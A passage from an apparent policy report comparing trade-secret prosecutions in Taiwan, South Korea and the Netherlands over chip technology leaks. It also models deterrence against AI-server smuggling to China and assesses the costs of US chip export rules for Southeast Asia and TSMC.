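Under the statute, both offences carry a prison term and the court may add a fine, although the Taipei Times (2023) described the two penalties as alternatives. If the offender gained more than the maximum fine, the court can set the fine at two to ten times the gain. Attempts are also crimes. Someone who confesses throughout the investigation and trial can get a shorter sentence, and someone who surrenders can escape punishment.

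These penalties are much heavier than the Foreign Trade Act's five-year maximum for unauthorised exports. They are also heavier than some of the National Security Act's own penalties for political spying. Leaking official secrets to China carries one to seven years in prison under the Act, a contrast the same newspaper commentary criticised.

### The TSMC and Tokyo Electron case

The first big test of the new offences involved the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, one of TSMC's main suppliers. Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary. Prosecutors said that between late 2023 and early 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information to help his new employer sell TSMC more equipment for its most advanced processes.

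The information included trade secrets about etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its newest. Etching removes material from a silicon wafer to form the circuits. According to the prosecutors, Chen and his contacts photographed and copied the material so that Tokyo Electron could evaluate and improve its own machines. Courthouse News reports that, in the judge's view, Chen used his relationships with former colleagues to get the material.

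TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors began detaining suspects later that month, and Fortune (2025) reported six arrests. Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee of its Taiwan unit and said it was cooperating.

Prosecutors indicted Chen and two TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, in August 2025 and sought prison terms of 14, nine and seven years. On 27 April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave the three men ten, three and two years, according to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026). It sentenced another TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, to six years. Lu Yi-yin, an employee of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit, received a suspended ten-month term and a fine of NT$1 million.

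The Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). This was less than 13 months after TSMC went to the authorities. The Act sends these cases directly to the specialised court, which probably sped up the process.

Ko's two-year sentence is shorter than the minimum for either offence in the Act. The court may have reduced his sentence because he confessed, or convicted him of a less serious offence. Chen Li-ming's ten-year sentence is the maximum for one count of using core secrets abroad, so prosecutors who sought 14 years must have relied on several counts or on the more serious offence.

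This was also the first case against a company under the Act. When an employee commits one of these offences in the course of work, the employer can also be fined unless its representative did everything possible to prevent the crime. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit had failed to supervise Chen properly. They also found TSMC secrets still in the company's cloud storage, including some about manufacturing chips below 14 nanometres.

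The court fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), NT$30 million more than prosecutors had requested. It agreed to suspend the fine if the company instead paid the same total, with NT$100 million going to TSMC in compensation and NT$50 million to the treasury. The group has annual sales of well over US$10 billion, so the damage to its relationship with TSMC probably mattered more than the money.

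### Why prosecute a supplier from a friendly country?

The 2022 amendments were a response to Chinese efforts to recruit Taiwanese engineers, the Taipei Times (2022) explained. But the company on trial, Tokyo Electron, is from Japan, one of Taiwan's closest partners. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties, and prosecutors described a plan to win more business from TSMC itself.

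Under the Act, economic espionage requires a link to a foreign government or a body it controls, which would be hard to show for a private Japanese company. The offence of using core secrets abroad requires only an intention that someone use them in another country, whether Japan or China. Prosecutors included that offence in the indictment.

TSMC also had a good commercial reason to object. Tokyo Electron sells equipment to TSMC's competitors, such as Samsung and Intel, so anything it learned from TSMC's etching process could have improved their tools. Taiwan's government accepted some friction with a friendly country to prevent that. No US export control required it to, and the case had little to do with keeping chips from China.

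### South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act

South Korea's law has two levels of protection, one for a wide range of "industrial technology" and another for a smaller group within it, "national core technologies", whose loss would seriously harm national security or the economy. CSET's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), an English translation, describes the law's aim as preventing transfers of vital technology to foreign countries or companies without the government's knowledge.

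Leaking a national core technology abroad now carries at least three years in prison. The Act sets no maximum for this offence, so the general 30-year limit on fixed prison terms applies. Offenders also face a fine. Amendments in force since 22 July 2025 raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (about US$4.7 million), according to Financial News.

The less visible change is to the state of mind prosecutors must prove. They used to have to prove that a person leaked technology for the purpose of having it used abroad, and courts would not infer that purpose merely from a knowing leak of protected technology. An engineer who gave a recipe to a new employer in China could say he only wanted to keep his job.

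According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, a 2023 amendment changed some of the Act's prohibitions to require knowledge rather than purpose. The bill behind the 2025 changes extended this approach to penalties for leaking core technology, so that an engineer could be punished if they knew that someone would use the technology abroad, even if that was not their purpose. A person must still know what is happening, so the Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms* overstates the change when it says that even unintentional leaks are now punishable.

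The 2025 amendments also help the government find out who holds sensitive technology. According to Chambers, officials can require a company to have its technology assessed, and companies that hold national core technology must register. If a foreign buyer takes over such a company without the required report to the government, the trade minister can suspend or reverse the deal.

Police began a 100-day crackdown two days after the amendments took effect. They had referred 27 cases of overseas leaks to prosecutors in 2024, up from nine in 2021. China was the destination in 20 of the 27, but three involved the United States. Some of the increase may reflect more police work rather than more theft.

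### From Samsung to CXMT

The best-known Korean cases concern ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker. Chipmakers stack DRAM to produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors, so progress at CXMT could eventually make China less dependent on Samsung and SK Hynix for this memory.

CXMT hired several former Samsung employees in 2016. According to investigators, one of them, an engineer named Park, had hand-copied Samsung's plan for making 18-nanometre DRAM onto 12 pages before he left. The plan set out roughly 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment and conditions for each. Park has not stood trial and is the subject of an Interpol notice.

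Another recruit, Jeon, had spent 28 years at Samsung and managed CXMT's investment in equipment. He testified that CXMT's own plan was far from complete until Park arrived, and that its sequence of steps hardly changed afterwards. In 2018 the company committed 1.5 trillion won to buying all the equipment for its target capacity at once, which Jeon said it could do only because it was certain the process would work. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT*, which gives this account, reports that the leak came to light by chance in 2022, when investigators looking into a different company's stolen technology searched a server and found photographs of Samsung's plan.

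CXMT paid Jeon about 2.9 billion won over six years. He received a seven-year sentence in April 2026, and the Seoul High Court reduced it to five years in October, although it said he deserved severe condemnation. He had not worked directly on chip development, and his testimony had helped the court in another CXMT case, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*.

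In February 2025, a court sentenced Kim, who led CXMT's first development team, to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won. Five months later, an appeal court reduced the prison term to six years, partly because he had cooperated with prosecutors, as Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025) reports.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that accomplices commit a separate crime each time they pass a trade secret to one another, according to Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?* (2026). The ruling greatly widened criminal liability in principle, but at the April retrial Kim's sentence rose by only four months, to six years and four months. Prosecutors had asked for 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea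 over China leak*. The court left his fine at 200 million won. Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case* reports that a former executive at a partner company received three months.

Sentences can be far lower when the technology is less important or the leak is smaller. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month term for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked image sensor secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a new job, as Wang (2026) reports in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*.

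### The Dutch conviction over ASML and NXP files

In July 2025 the Rotterdam District Court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison. He had worked for ASML and for NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. Over more than four years he copied files from both companies, and between January 2023 and August 2024 he shared some of them with a contact in Russia through messaging apps and an online storage service. The files contained information about setting up chip production lines.

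The court convicted him of computer intrusion and of giving technical assistance to Russia in breach of EU sanctions. It acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). He admitted breaking into the systems but denied being a spy.

Prosecutors had asked for four years for the former ASML employee and accused him of selling the documents, NL Times' *Dutch prosecutors seek 4-year prison term for Russian ex-ASML worker* (2025) reported before the verdict. They pointed to €43,900 in cash he had deposited in his bank account since 2021. The judges did not accept the deposits as proof that Russia had paid him, and Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025) attributes the shorter sentence to the lack of evidence.

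Some of the files were out of date, but the court did not treat that as an excuse. It reasoned that old information could still be very valuable to a country with less expertise, according to Radio Svoboda's *У Нідерландах засудили 43-річного інженера*. The same reasoning applies to older chipmaking know-how in China.

Yvo Amar, a Dutch lawyer interviewed in WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025), believed the engineer's case was the country's first about exporting technical assistance digitally. He said prosecutors could also have used export control law but probably chose sanctions law for technical reasons. A broader Dutch espionage offence took effect in May 2025, too late to cover the engineer's conduct, which had ended in August 2024.

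### Do domestic interests explain firmer enforcement?

Taiwan's record suggests that governments act more firmly when their own industry is the victim. Its legislature made economic espionage a serious crime in 2022, but more than four years later the government had not made it a crime to send AI chips to China. Even the short list of equipment that Taiwan does restrict for China began as a way to protect its companies from competitors. An export-control case often means prosecuting a local company for a profitable sale, while a theft case usually helps a local company whose technology was stolen.

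Access to evidence also explains a good deal of the difference between these cases. TSMC investigated its own staff before it called the authorities. In the Dutch case, both employers discovered the unauthorised access and reported it, and NXP says it cooperated with prosecutors. Singapore's police were still asking for a US supplier's records months after they began investigating Megaspeed. If Supermicro had been as eager to help as TSMC was, the Singapore case might have moved faster even with the government's motives unchanged.

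The Dutch cases fit the domestic-interest explanation less well. Prosecutors in Rotterdam relied on sanctions meant to weaken Russia's military, although the victims were Dutch companies. Two months earlier, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a court in The Hague had sentenced a company manager to 18 months for sending dual-use electronics and other goods to Russia, mostly through the Maldives. That case did not depend on the loss of a Dutch company's secrets. The Netherlands had helped adopt the sanctions and was bound by them, whereas Singapore is not bound by the US chip controls.

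Domestic interests explain what Taiwan chooses to criminalise better than they explain how individual cases end. In court, a cooperative victim and evidence available domestically seem to matter at least as much as those interests. Firm sentences also don't show how many thefts go undetected. Investigators found the photographs by chance, for example, about six years after Samsung's DRAM plan was stolen.

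### Low sentences, difficult proof and engineers' careers

Even successful prosecutions often end well below what prosecutors want:

| Defendant | Prosecutors sought | Court imposed | Range for the main offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, Taiwan | 14 years | 10 years | 3–10 years per count for use abroad |
| Wu Ping-chun, Taiwan | 9 years | 3 years | 3–10 years per count for use abroad |
| Kim, South Korea | 20 years | 6 years 4 months | 3–30 years under the current Act |
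| Former ASML and NXP engineer, Netherlands | 4 years | 3 years | Up to 6 years for a deliberate sanctions breach |

The Korean comparison is a little unfair, because the CXMT case began in 2016, when the maximum penalty was lower. Lenient treatment can also serve a purpose. Jeon denied everything at his first trial but confessed on appeal, and his testimony may help prosecutors in the ongoing trials of other former Samsung employees.

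In *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology*, Son, Lee and Kim (2026) doubt that even the original seven-year sentence was enough to deter others. They want judges to consider the value of the technology and the development time that the competitor saved. CXMT's share of the DRAM market grew from 1% in 2022 to 7.6% in early 2026, making it the world's fourth-largest producer. The stolen plan was only part of the reason, since CXMT also bought patents from the German company Qimonda and hired experienced people from several countries. A court that based a sentence on CXMT's gains would have to separate the effect of the theft from the effects of those patents and hires.

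Besides intent and purpose, prosecutors must prove that the information belongs to a protected category, which is also hard. In May 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court sent back a case that depended on whether the design of an ultrapure-water system for chip factories counted as protected technology under an older version of the Act. Factories need such water to clean wafers, but a technology can be useful without being on the official list.

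A broad list also burdens engineers. When Taiwan's legislature created the new offences in 2022, it also barred some employees in key industries from travelling to China without permission, according to the Taipei Times (2022). South Korea's Act provides for managing the job changes of specialists in national core technologies. Such rules affect many people who do not intend to steal anything. An engineer with 20 years' experience of etching can hardly work for another chipmaker without using what he has learned, and it is not always clear how much of that is his own skill and how much is his former employer's secret.

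Engineers also leave for ordinary reasons. Jeon left Samsung in 2015, when many people were leaving the memory business during a downturn, and CXMT offered its Korean recruits at least twice their previous pay after tax. Son and colleagues argue that controls on people are not enough to keep the best engineers at home. They recommend long-term bonuses, shares, research careers that do not require moving into management, and later jobs at universities or domestic suppliers.

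They also propose letting Korean courts ban the use of stolen technology before anyone is indicted. A quick order might stop a leak from spreading within South Korea or to a company with assets there. It would have much less effect on a factory in Hefei, where CXMT could ignore it unless a Chinese court enforced it.

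## Are the penalties large enough to deter smuggling?

Taiwan's legislators want to double the maximum prison term for sending controlled chips to China and more than triple the maximum fine. Even the higher fine is tiny compared with the profit prosecutors allege in the Keelung case. Confiscation, lost stock and prison would hurt a smuggler far more, but only if he is caught.

### The economic theory of deterrence

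The usual starting point is *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted in 1974. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect it to leave them better off than a legal use of the same time and money. He wrote the expected value of an offence as:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the gain from the offence, p is the chance of conviction and f is the punishment, expressed in money. U measures how much the offender values a given sum. Becker calculated the cost of a prison term by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on freedom, so the same sentence costs a well-paid executive more than a warehouse worker.

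Raising either the chance of conviction (p) or the punishment (f) makes the offence less attractive. For someone indifferent to risk, a 10% rise in either has the same effect. Someone who dislikes risk responds more to a heavier punishment, and someone who enjoys it responds more to a higher chance of conviction.

Raising the chance of conviction requires more police, inspectors and judges, while a longer maximum sentence costs a government almost nothing to enact. Becker thought this helped to explain why countries that caught few criminals often punished them harshly. But he also suggested that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment seems excessive, in which case harsher penalties lower the chance of conviction.

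Most of the evidence suggests that likely punishment deters crime better than severe punishment. Becker cited two early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which usually found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed several decades of later research in 2013 and concluded that the chance of being caught deters people much more reliably than the length of the sentence.

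That research mostly concerns crimes such as burglary and assault, which people often commit on impulse. Diverting AI servers takes months of planning, and the people involved can work out their likely profit from invoices and price lists. They may well pay more attention to the size of a penalty than burglars do, so Becker's arithmetic probably describes them better than it describes most offenders.

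### What would make the Keelung sale unprofitable?

Suppose a group stands to gain G from a scheme, faces a fine of F and has a chance p of conviction. If it can keep its profit after a conviction, its expected return is:

G − pF

The alleged profit in the Keelung case was about NT$600 million. The Foreign Trade Act's maximum fine is NT$3 million, so the group would keep about NT$597 million even if conviction were certain. With the proposed maximum of NT$10 million, it would keep about NT$590 million. In 2012, the maximum fine was NT$1.5 million, with the same five-year prison term, according to *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012).

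If a court confiscates the profit, the expected return becomes:

(1 − p)G − pF

The group's expected profit reaches zero when the probability of conviction, p, equals G/(G + F), where G is the gain from smuggling and F is the fine. With a fine of NT$10 million, the group breaks even at 600/610, or about 98%. With the current fine, it breaks even at 99.5%. Confiscation greatly reduces what a convicted group keeps, but the group would still expect to profit unless conviction were almost certain, because even if convicted, it would end up roughly where it started.

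Taiwan's courts can probably confiscate profits from smuggling already, because the general provisions of the *Criminal Code of the Republic of China* (2022) apply to other criminal laws unless those laws provide otherwise.

A smuggler can also lose stock. In the Keelung case, 56 servers never left Taiwan. Their cost can be roughly estimated from a US indictment that mentions an order for 27 servers with H100 chips at about US$7.6 million, or US$280,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At that price, 56 servers would cost nearly US$16 million, or about NT$470 million at NT$30 to the dollar. The Keelung servers held newer chips and probably cost more.

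Prison is harder to price. Suppose two organisers each value a year of freedom at NT$10 million, about US$330,000. Five years each would then cost them NT$100 million in total, and ten years each would cost NT$200 million. If S is the value of the lost stock and J the cost of prison, the group breaks even when:

p = G/(G + F + S + J)

The table shows the chance of conviction at which the group breaks even as each loss is added, assuming the court imposes the maximum penalty.

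| Losses on conviction | Current maximum (5 years, NT$3 million) | Proposed maximum (10 years, NT$10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | Always profitable | Always profitable |
| Fine and confiscated profit | 99.5% | 98% |
| The same, plus 56 lost servers | 56% | 56% |
| The same, plus prison at NT$10 million a year | 51% | 47% |
| The same, but with prison at NT$50 million a year | 38% | 29% |

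In the first four rows, losing the servers matters more than any other factor except confiscation. The proposed increase in penalties makes a real difference only if the organisers value their freedom very highly. Without confiscation, the group in the fourth row would still make a net gain of NT$27 million under the current maximum penalty, even if conviction were certain.

These figures rest on one group's alleged profit and an assumed price for its stock, and they treat the group as a single person although its members had very different shares. The larger of the Supermicro managers' alleged bonuses was about US$84,000. If a year in prison is valued at NT$10 million, the five years that prosecutors want would outweigh that bonus once the chance of conviction exceeded about 5%. Deterring the organisers would have required a chance of around 50%. Albatron's chief executive allegedly advanced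 the money for the servers, so part of the loss of the last batch may fall on him as a lender rather than on the people who kept the profit.

### Maximum penalties and actual sentences

Taiwan's proposed maximum would bring it level with Malaysia's prison term, but its fines would still be much lower than Malaysia's.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Sentences for AI chip diversion by early December 2026 |
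|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: Foreign Trade Act, once the ministry restricts AI chips for China | 5 years, NT$3 million (about US$100,000), or both; NT$3 million for a company | None |
| Taiwan: proposed Article 27-3 | 10 years, with a possible fine of NT$5–10 million (about US$170,000–330,000) | Not yet law |
| Singapore: fraud by false representation | 20 years, a fine, or both | No verdicts |
| Singapore: money laundering | 10 years, S$500,000 (about US$390,000), or both; for a company, S$1 million or twice the criminal benefit, whichever is higher | No verdicts |
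| Malaysia: Strategic Trade Act | 10 years, RM10 million (about US$2.5 million), or both; RM20 million for a company | No charges announced over the two airport seizures |
| United States: Export Control Reform Act | 20 years, US$1 million, or both, per violation | One year and one day in a Los Angeles case |

The offences are not quite comparable, because Singapore's fraud charge does not depend on the type of goods, while Malaysia's law may require a suspected link to weapons.

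The United States has the longest experience of such cases, and its sentences have been far below the maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). He appears to be the defendant who pleaded guilty in January over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, 2026). A guilty plea usually shortens a sentence, but this sentence was still only about a twentieth of the 20-year maximum given by the U.S. Department of Justice.

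An older case led to a harsher sentence. Yi-Chi Shih, an engineer who schemed to obtain chips with military uses for China, was convicted at trial. The court sentenced him to 63 months in prison, fined him US$300,000 and ordered him to pay about US$363,000 to the US tax authority, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. An associate who pleaded guilty to smuggling got 18 months' probation and a US$5,000 fine.

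The largest AI chip cases will be a better test. The Indian Express reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts over the alleged diversion of US$2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, a judge is due to sentence him in September 2027, almost four years after the scheme allegedly began. For now, smugglers have little except the one-year sentence by which to judge their risk.

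US law also allows fines that rise with the gain from the crime. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. They and others had exported or tried to export at least US$160 million of Nvidia chips, and the company and its owner had received more than US$50 million from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The company faced a fine of up to twice the gross gain, according to the Real America's Voice article *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*. In the Keelung example, a fine of twice the profit would be NT$1.2 billion, or 120 times the proposed Taiwanese maximum.

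### Which change would deter most?

Suppose the Keelung group had a 10% chance of conviction, a figure chosen only for illustration. With confiscation, the loss of 56 servers, the current maximum penalties and prison priced at NT$10 million a year, its expected return would be about NT$483 million. Single changes would reduce that by very different amounts:

| Change | Fall in expected return |
|---|---|
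| Raise the fine from NT$3 million to NT$10 million | NT$0.7 million |
| Raise the prison term from 5 to 10 years | NT$10 million |
| Double the chance of conviction to 20% | NT$117 million |
| Fine the group twice its profit | NT$120 million |

Doubling the chance of conviction has such a large effect because it doubles the expected cost of the fine, the confiscation, the lost stock and the prison term. A longer sentence raises only the last of these. More inspections would therefore probably deter organisers most, but even if the chance of conviction doubled, this group's expected return would still be NT$365 million.

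Inspections also work when a prosecution fails. Malaysian customs has seized two shipments worth about US$25 million in total without announcing a charge, and the owners have presumably lost the servers. In the Taiwan case, the alleged profit was about US$287,000 for each server that reached China, roughly the cost of an H100 server in the US indictment. At that profit and cost, a smuggler would have to lose about half the servers before seizures alone wiped out the profit. If each server cost US$500,000, losing just over a third would be enough.

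The chance of being caught also grows with each shipment. If customs officers had a 10% chance of detecting each one, a group that sent seven would have about a 52% chance of being caught. That is just above the break-even point under Taiwan's current maximum penalty, provided that detection led to conviction and the court also took the profits from the earlier shipments. A group could send fewer, larger shipments, but it would then lose more if officers found one.

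Inspectors can be deceived, though. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, the US indictment accuses Sun and another broker of setting out thousands of non-working servers to get through a Commerce Department check. Detection also does not always lead to enforcement. In the case over the 27 H100 servers, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official soon after the shipment to say that all of them had gone to China. US prosecutors did not charge the American seller, who is presumed innocent, until autumn 2026.

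In Taiwan, different agencies handle licensing, investigation and prosecution. An *Economic Daily News* editorial on 聯合新聞網 warned in November 2026 that without a clear division of work, heavy sentences could become merely symbolic. It called for more inspectors, more staff who can identify controlled technology, and agreed standards for referring cases to prosecutors. These measures would cost more than adding an article to the Foreign Trade Act, but they would raise the chance of conviction under either version of the law.

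In theory, a fine of twice the profit deters smuggling as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Lin Ching-fu's proposal to link Taiwan's fines to the value of the goods would have a similar effect. But the money is hard to collect. One of the two people who allegedly made the Keelung profit is on the run, and a trading company set up for a few shipments may have nothing left in its account. Large fines and confiscation both depend on investigators freezing assets early, as Singapore's police did with the house in the Aperia case.

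Confiscating the profit is the next most useful measure, though Taiwan probably allows it already. In the example, with a 10% chance of conviction, it would reduce the group's expected gain by about NT$60 million. Courts could double that reduction by taking the full sale price, because the group would then also lose what it had paid for the servers.

Company liability does little to deter a front company, because its owners can abandon it. It is a stronger deterrent for an established supplier or distributor, which could lose far more from a trading suspension under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act than from the fine. That risk gives the business a reason to check its buyers and its own sales staff, which raises the chance that someone notices a diversion.

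Longer prison terms would deter the insiders more than the organisers, because a sales manager risks a career for a bonus of US$84,000, while an organiser expects millions. But five years already far outweighs that bonus. If the allegations are true, the managers probably thought that nobody would catch them, and a ten-year maximum would not have changed their minds.

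## What do lax and strict enforcement each cost a smaller state?

More inspections deter smugglers better than longer prison sentences do, but a government has to pay for the inspectors, and its companies may lose Chinese customers. If it enforces the controls too loosely, the United States may restrict its supply of chips, as it did to Singapore and Malaysia in November 2026. But some of the two countries' losses since then have little to do with how well they enforced the controls.

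### After the November 2026 rule

Within about a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a reprint of a Financial Times article, cites three unnamed people. They said server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, and that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment, and Singapore said on 27 November that it had not confirmed the report. An executive at a cloud provider complained that the 90-day deadline for existing data centres was running but nobody knew how to apply for a licence.

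According to the same article, some bankers also stopped issuing about US$500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, might drop a planned deal to lease computing power from Aolani.

Delays are expensive for such companies because they borrow heavily to buy chips. The French bank Natixis cites a cost model in which a cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips, bought mostly with debt, must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. If the cluster is rented for the rest of the year, it can sit idle for about 2.4 months before its owner loses money, so three months without a tenant would cause a loss. Companies have raised US$48 billion in syndicated loans for South-east Asian data centres since 2023. The region's own banks provided 31% of this, more than any other group Natixis could identify, according to The Business Times'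 *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. Malaysia's largest bank is now checking its exposure, and Citigroup and Standard Chartered are asking clients to prove who uses their chips, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*.

The exemption for US companies has created a two-tier market that disadvantages even local operators with no Chinese customers. The bank DBS thinks investment could move to operators that face fewer regulatory hurdles, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*.

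Kenanga Investment Bank expects the change to have little effect on the Malaysian builders it follows, because most of their clients are US cloud companies (The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*). Malaysian builders won a record RM18.2 billion of data-centre contracts in 2026. Malaysia would keep the construction work and the electricity sales, but more of the income from renting out chips would probably go to American companies. US demand may not fill the gap. DBS could link only about 30% of the power that data centres in Malaysia had contracted for by June 2026 to companies with US headquarters.

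The forecast losses to Malaysia's economy as a whole are modest. In its worst case, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times. That case assumes a six-month disruption to data-centre operations and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. For comparison, the economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Malaysia's annual output is roughly RM2 trillion, so the loss would be nearly RM4 billion.

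Morgan Stanley is more pessimistic in one respect, estimating that growth in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could be about 0.2 percentage points lower in both 2027 and 2028, which would leave output in 2028 about 0.4% lower than otherwise. But it expects the slowdown to be temporary and US companies to fill some of the gap, according to Mint's *Morgan Stanley Sees Asean Stock Opportunity Despite US Chip Curb* (2026).

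### Which losses came from weak enforcement?

A loss is a cost of lax enforcement only if better enforcement would have prevented it. The clearest candidate is the fall in the share price of YTL Power, a Malaysian utility that owns the YTL group's data-centre business. The company lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November, according to The Straits Times. Investors already expected US action before BIS announced its rule on the 16th, but they were mainly trying to work out how much of YTL's capacity Megaspeed rented and whether its contracts would hold.

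If Malaysia had investigated Megaspeed's subsidiary a year earlier, YTL might still have lost the tenant, but it could have found out before it committed so much capacity. The RM5.5 billion is also nervous investors' estimate, and later trading can reverse it. It should not be added to CIMB's figure, which measures lost output.

Bank executives told the same newspaper that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. This too happened before the rule came out, because lenders were waiting to see what Washington would do.

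The licence requirement for the five countries is partly a result of weak enforcement. In July 2025 the US Commerce Department had a draft rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand over suspected smuggling, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Malaysia introduced its permit rule the same month, and the US draft never took effect in that form. A better enforcement record after that might have kept Malaysia off the list in 2026, though Singapore's inclusion suggests it might have made no difference.

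The control on remote access is different because it targets rented computing power rather than smuggling. Even if Malaysian customs had searched every crate at the airport, the control would still have been needed. An operator that loses ByteDance as a customer therefore does so because of the US rule. The wait for a licence to serve a Malaysian hospital, however, is at least partly the result of others diverting chips.

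Operators in the region have another reason to feel badly treated. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, 聯合新聞網 reported, citing documents that a House committee released in November. Approved chips are not always delivered, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said in July that only a small number of H200s had gone to China. But if the deliveries go ahead, US chip companies will be selling directly to some of the customers that Malaysian operators may have to turn away.

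### Could the United States fine TSMC?

TSMC, Taiwan's largest company, risks a US penalty over a chip it made for Sophgo that ended up in a Huawei AI processor. In October 2024 TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted company might have obtained the chip. In April 2025 two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of US$1 billion or more to settle a US investigation, according to the South China Morning Post.

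The US government can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules. A fine of US$1 billion would therefore require at least US$500 million in illegal sales. TSMC had made nearly three million of the chips, according to TechRider.ro's *TSMC ar putea primi o amendă de peste 1 miliard de dolari*, so US$500 million in sales would be about US$170 per chip.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued that TSMC should not have made the chip for any Chinese company, given the chip's design and the risk that Huawei would get it. TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that a contract manufacturer has a limited view of where its customers' products end up and may be unable to verify the features that determine whether a chip needs a licence. Both arguments have some merit, since TSMC could not follow the chips after delivery but knew that it was making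 a large AI chip for a Chinese designer.

There is no public sign of a fine so far. In the same report, TSMC wrote that it was still cooperating with requests for information, and it listed only a patent dispute as a material legal proceeding. A fine remains possible. BIS normally starts with a proposed charging letter, which is not usually public and gives the company 30 days to respond.

BIS has recently shown that it will impose the maximum penalty. In February 2026 the US toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about US$252 million, twice the value of the transactions, over equipment that its Korean subsidiary had sent or tried to send to SMIC. This was the second-largest penalty BIS had ever imposed in a case of its own, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026). But the US government has a reason to keep any penalty on TSMC manageable, because it wants the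 company to invest the US$100 billion in American factories that it promised in March 2025.

TSMC could afford a US$1 billion fine, which is a little over 1% of the cash its operations generated in 2025. The fine would fall on the company rather than the Taiwanese government, and it would punish weak customer checks more than weak government enforcement. Taiwan had not put Sophgo on its list of restricted buyers, but neither had the United States until January 2025.

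### Lost sales and paperwork

TSMC is already giving up Chinese orders to comply with the November rule. It has halted affected work at 16 nanometres and below for customers without a US licence and generally limits them to 28 and 40 nanometres, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. TSMC could previously check a design's computing power to show that the chip fell outside the controls, but it must now presume that these customers' advanced chips are controlled.

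The suspensions reportedly extend to smartphone chips. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* cites an industry insider who expected the US authorities to license most of these chips, but after delays that could hold up production. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also held back some shipments to designers outside China while it reviewed their compliance, though TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

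TSMC can probably bear these losses. In the third quarter of 2024, China provided 11% of its revenue and North America 71%, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers*. Other customers want the capacity. Because TSMC already follows the US rule, it would lose few additional sales under a matching Taiwanese law, which would affect server traders more.

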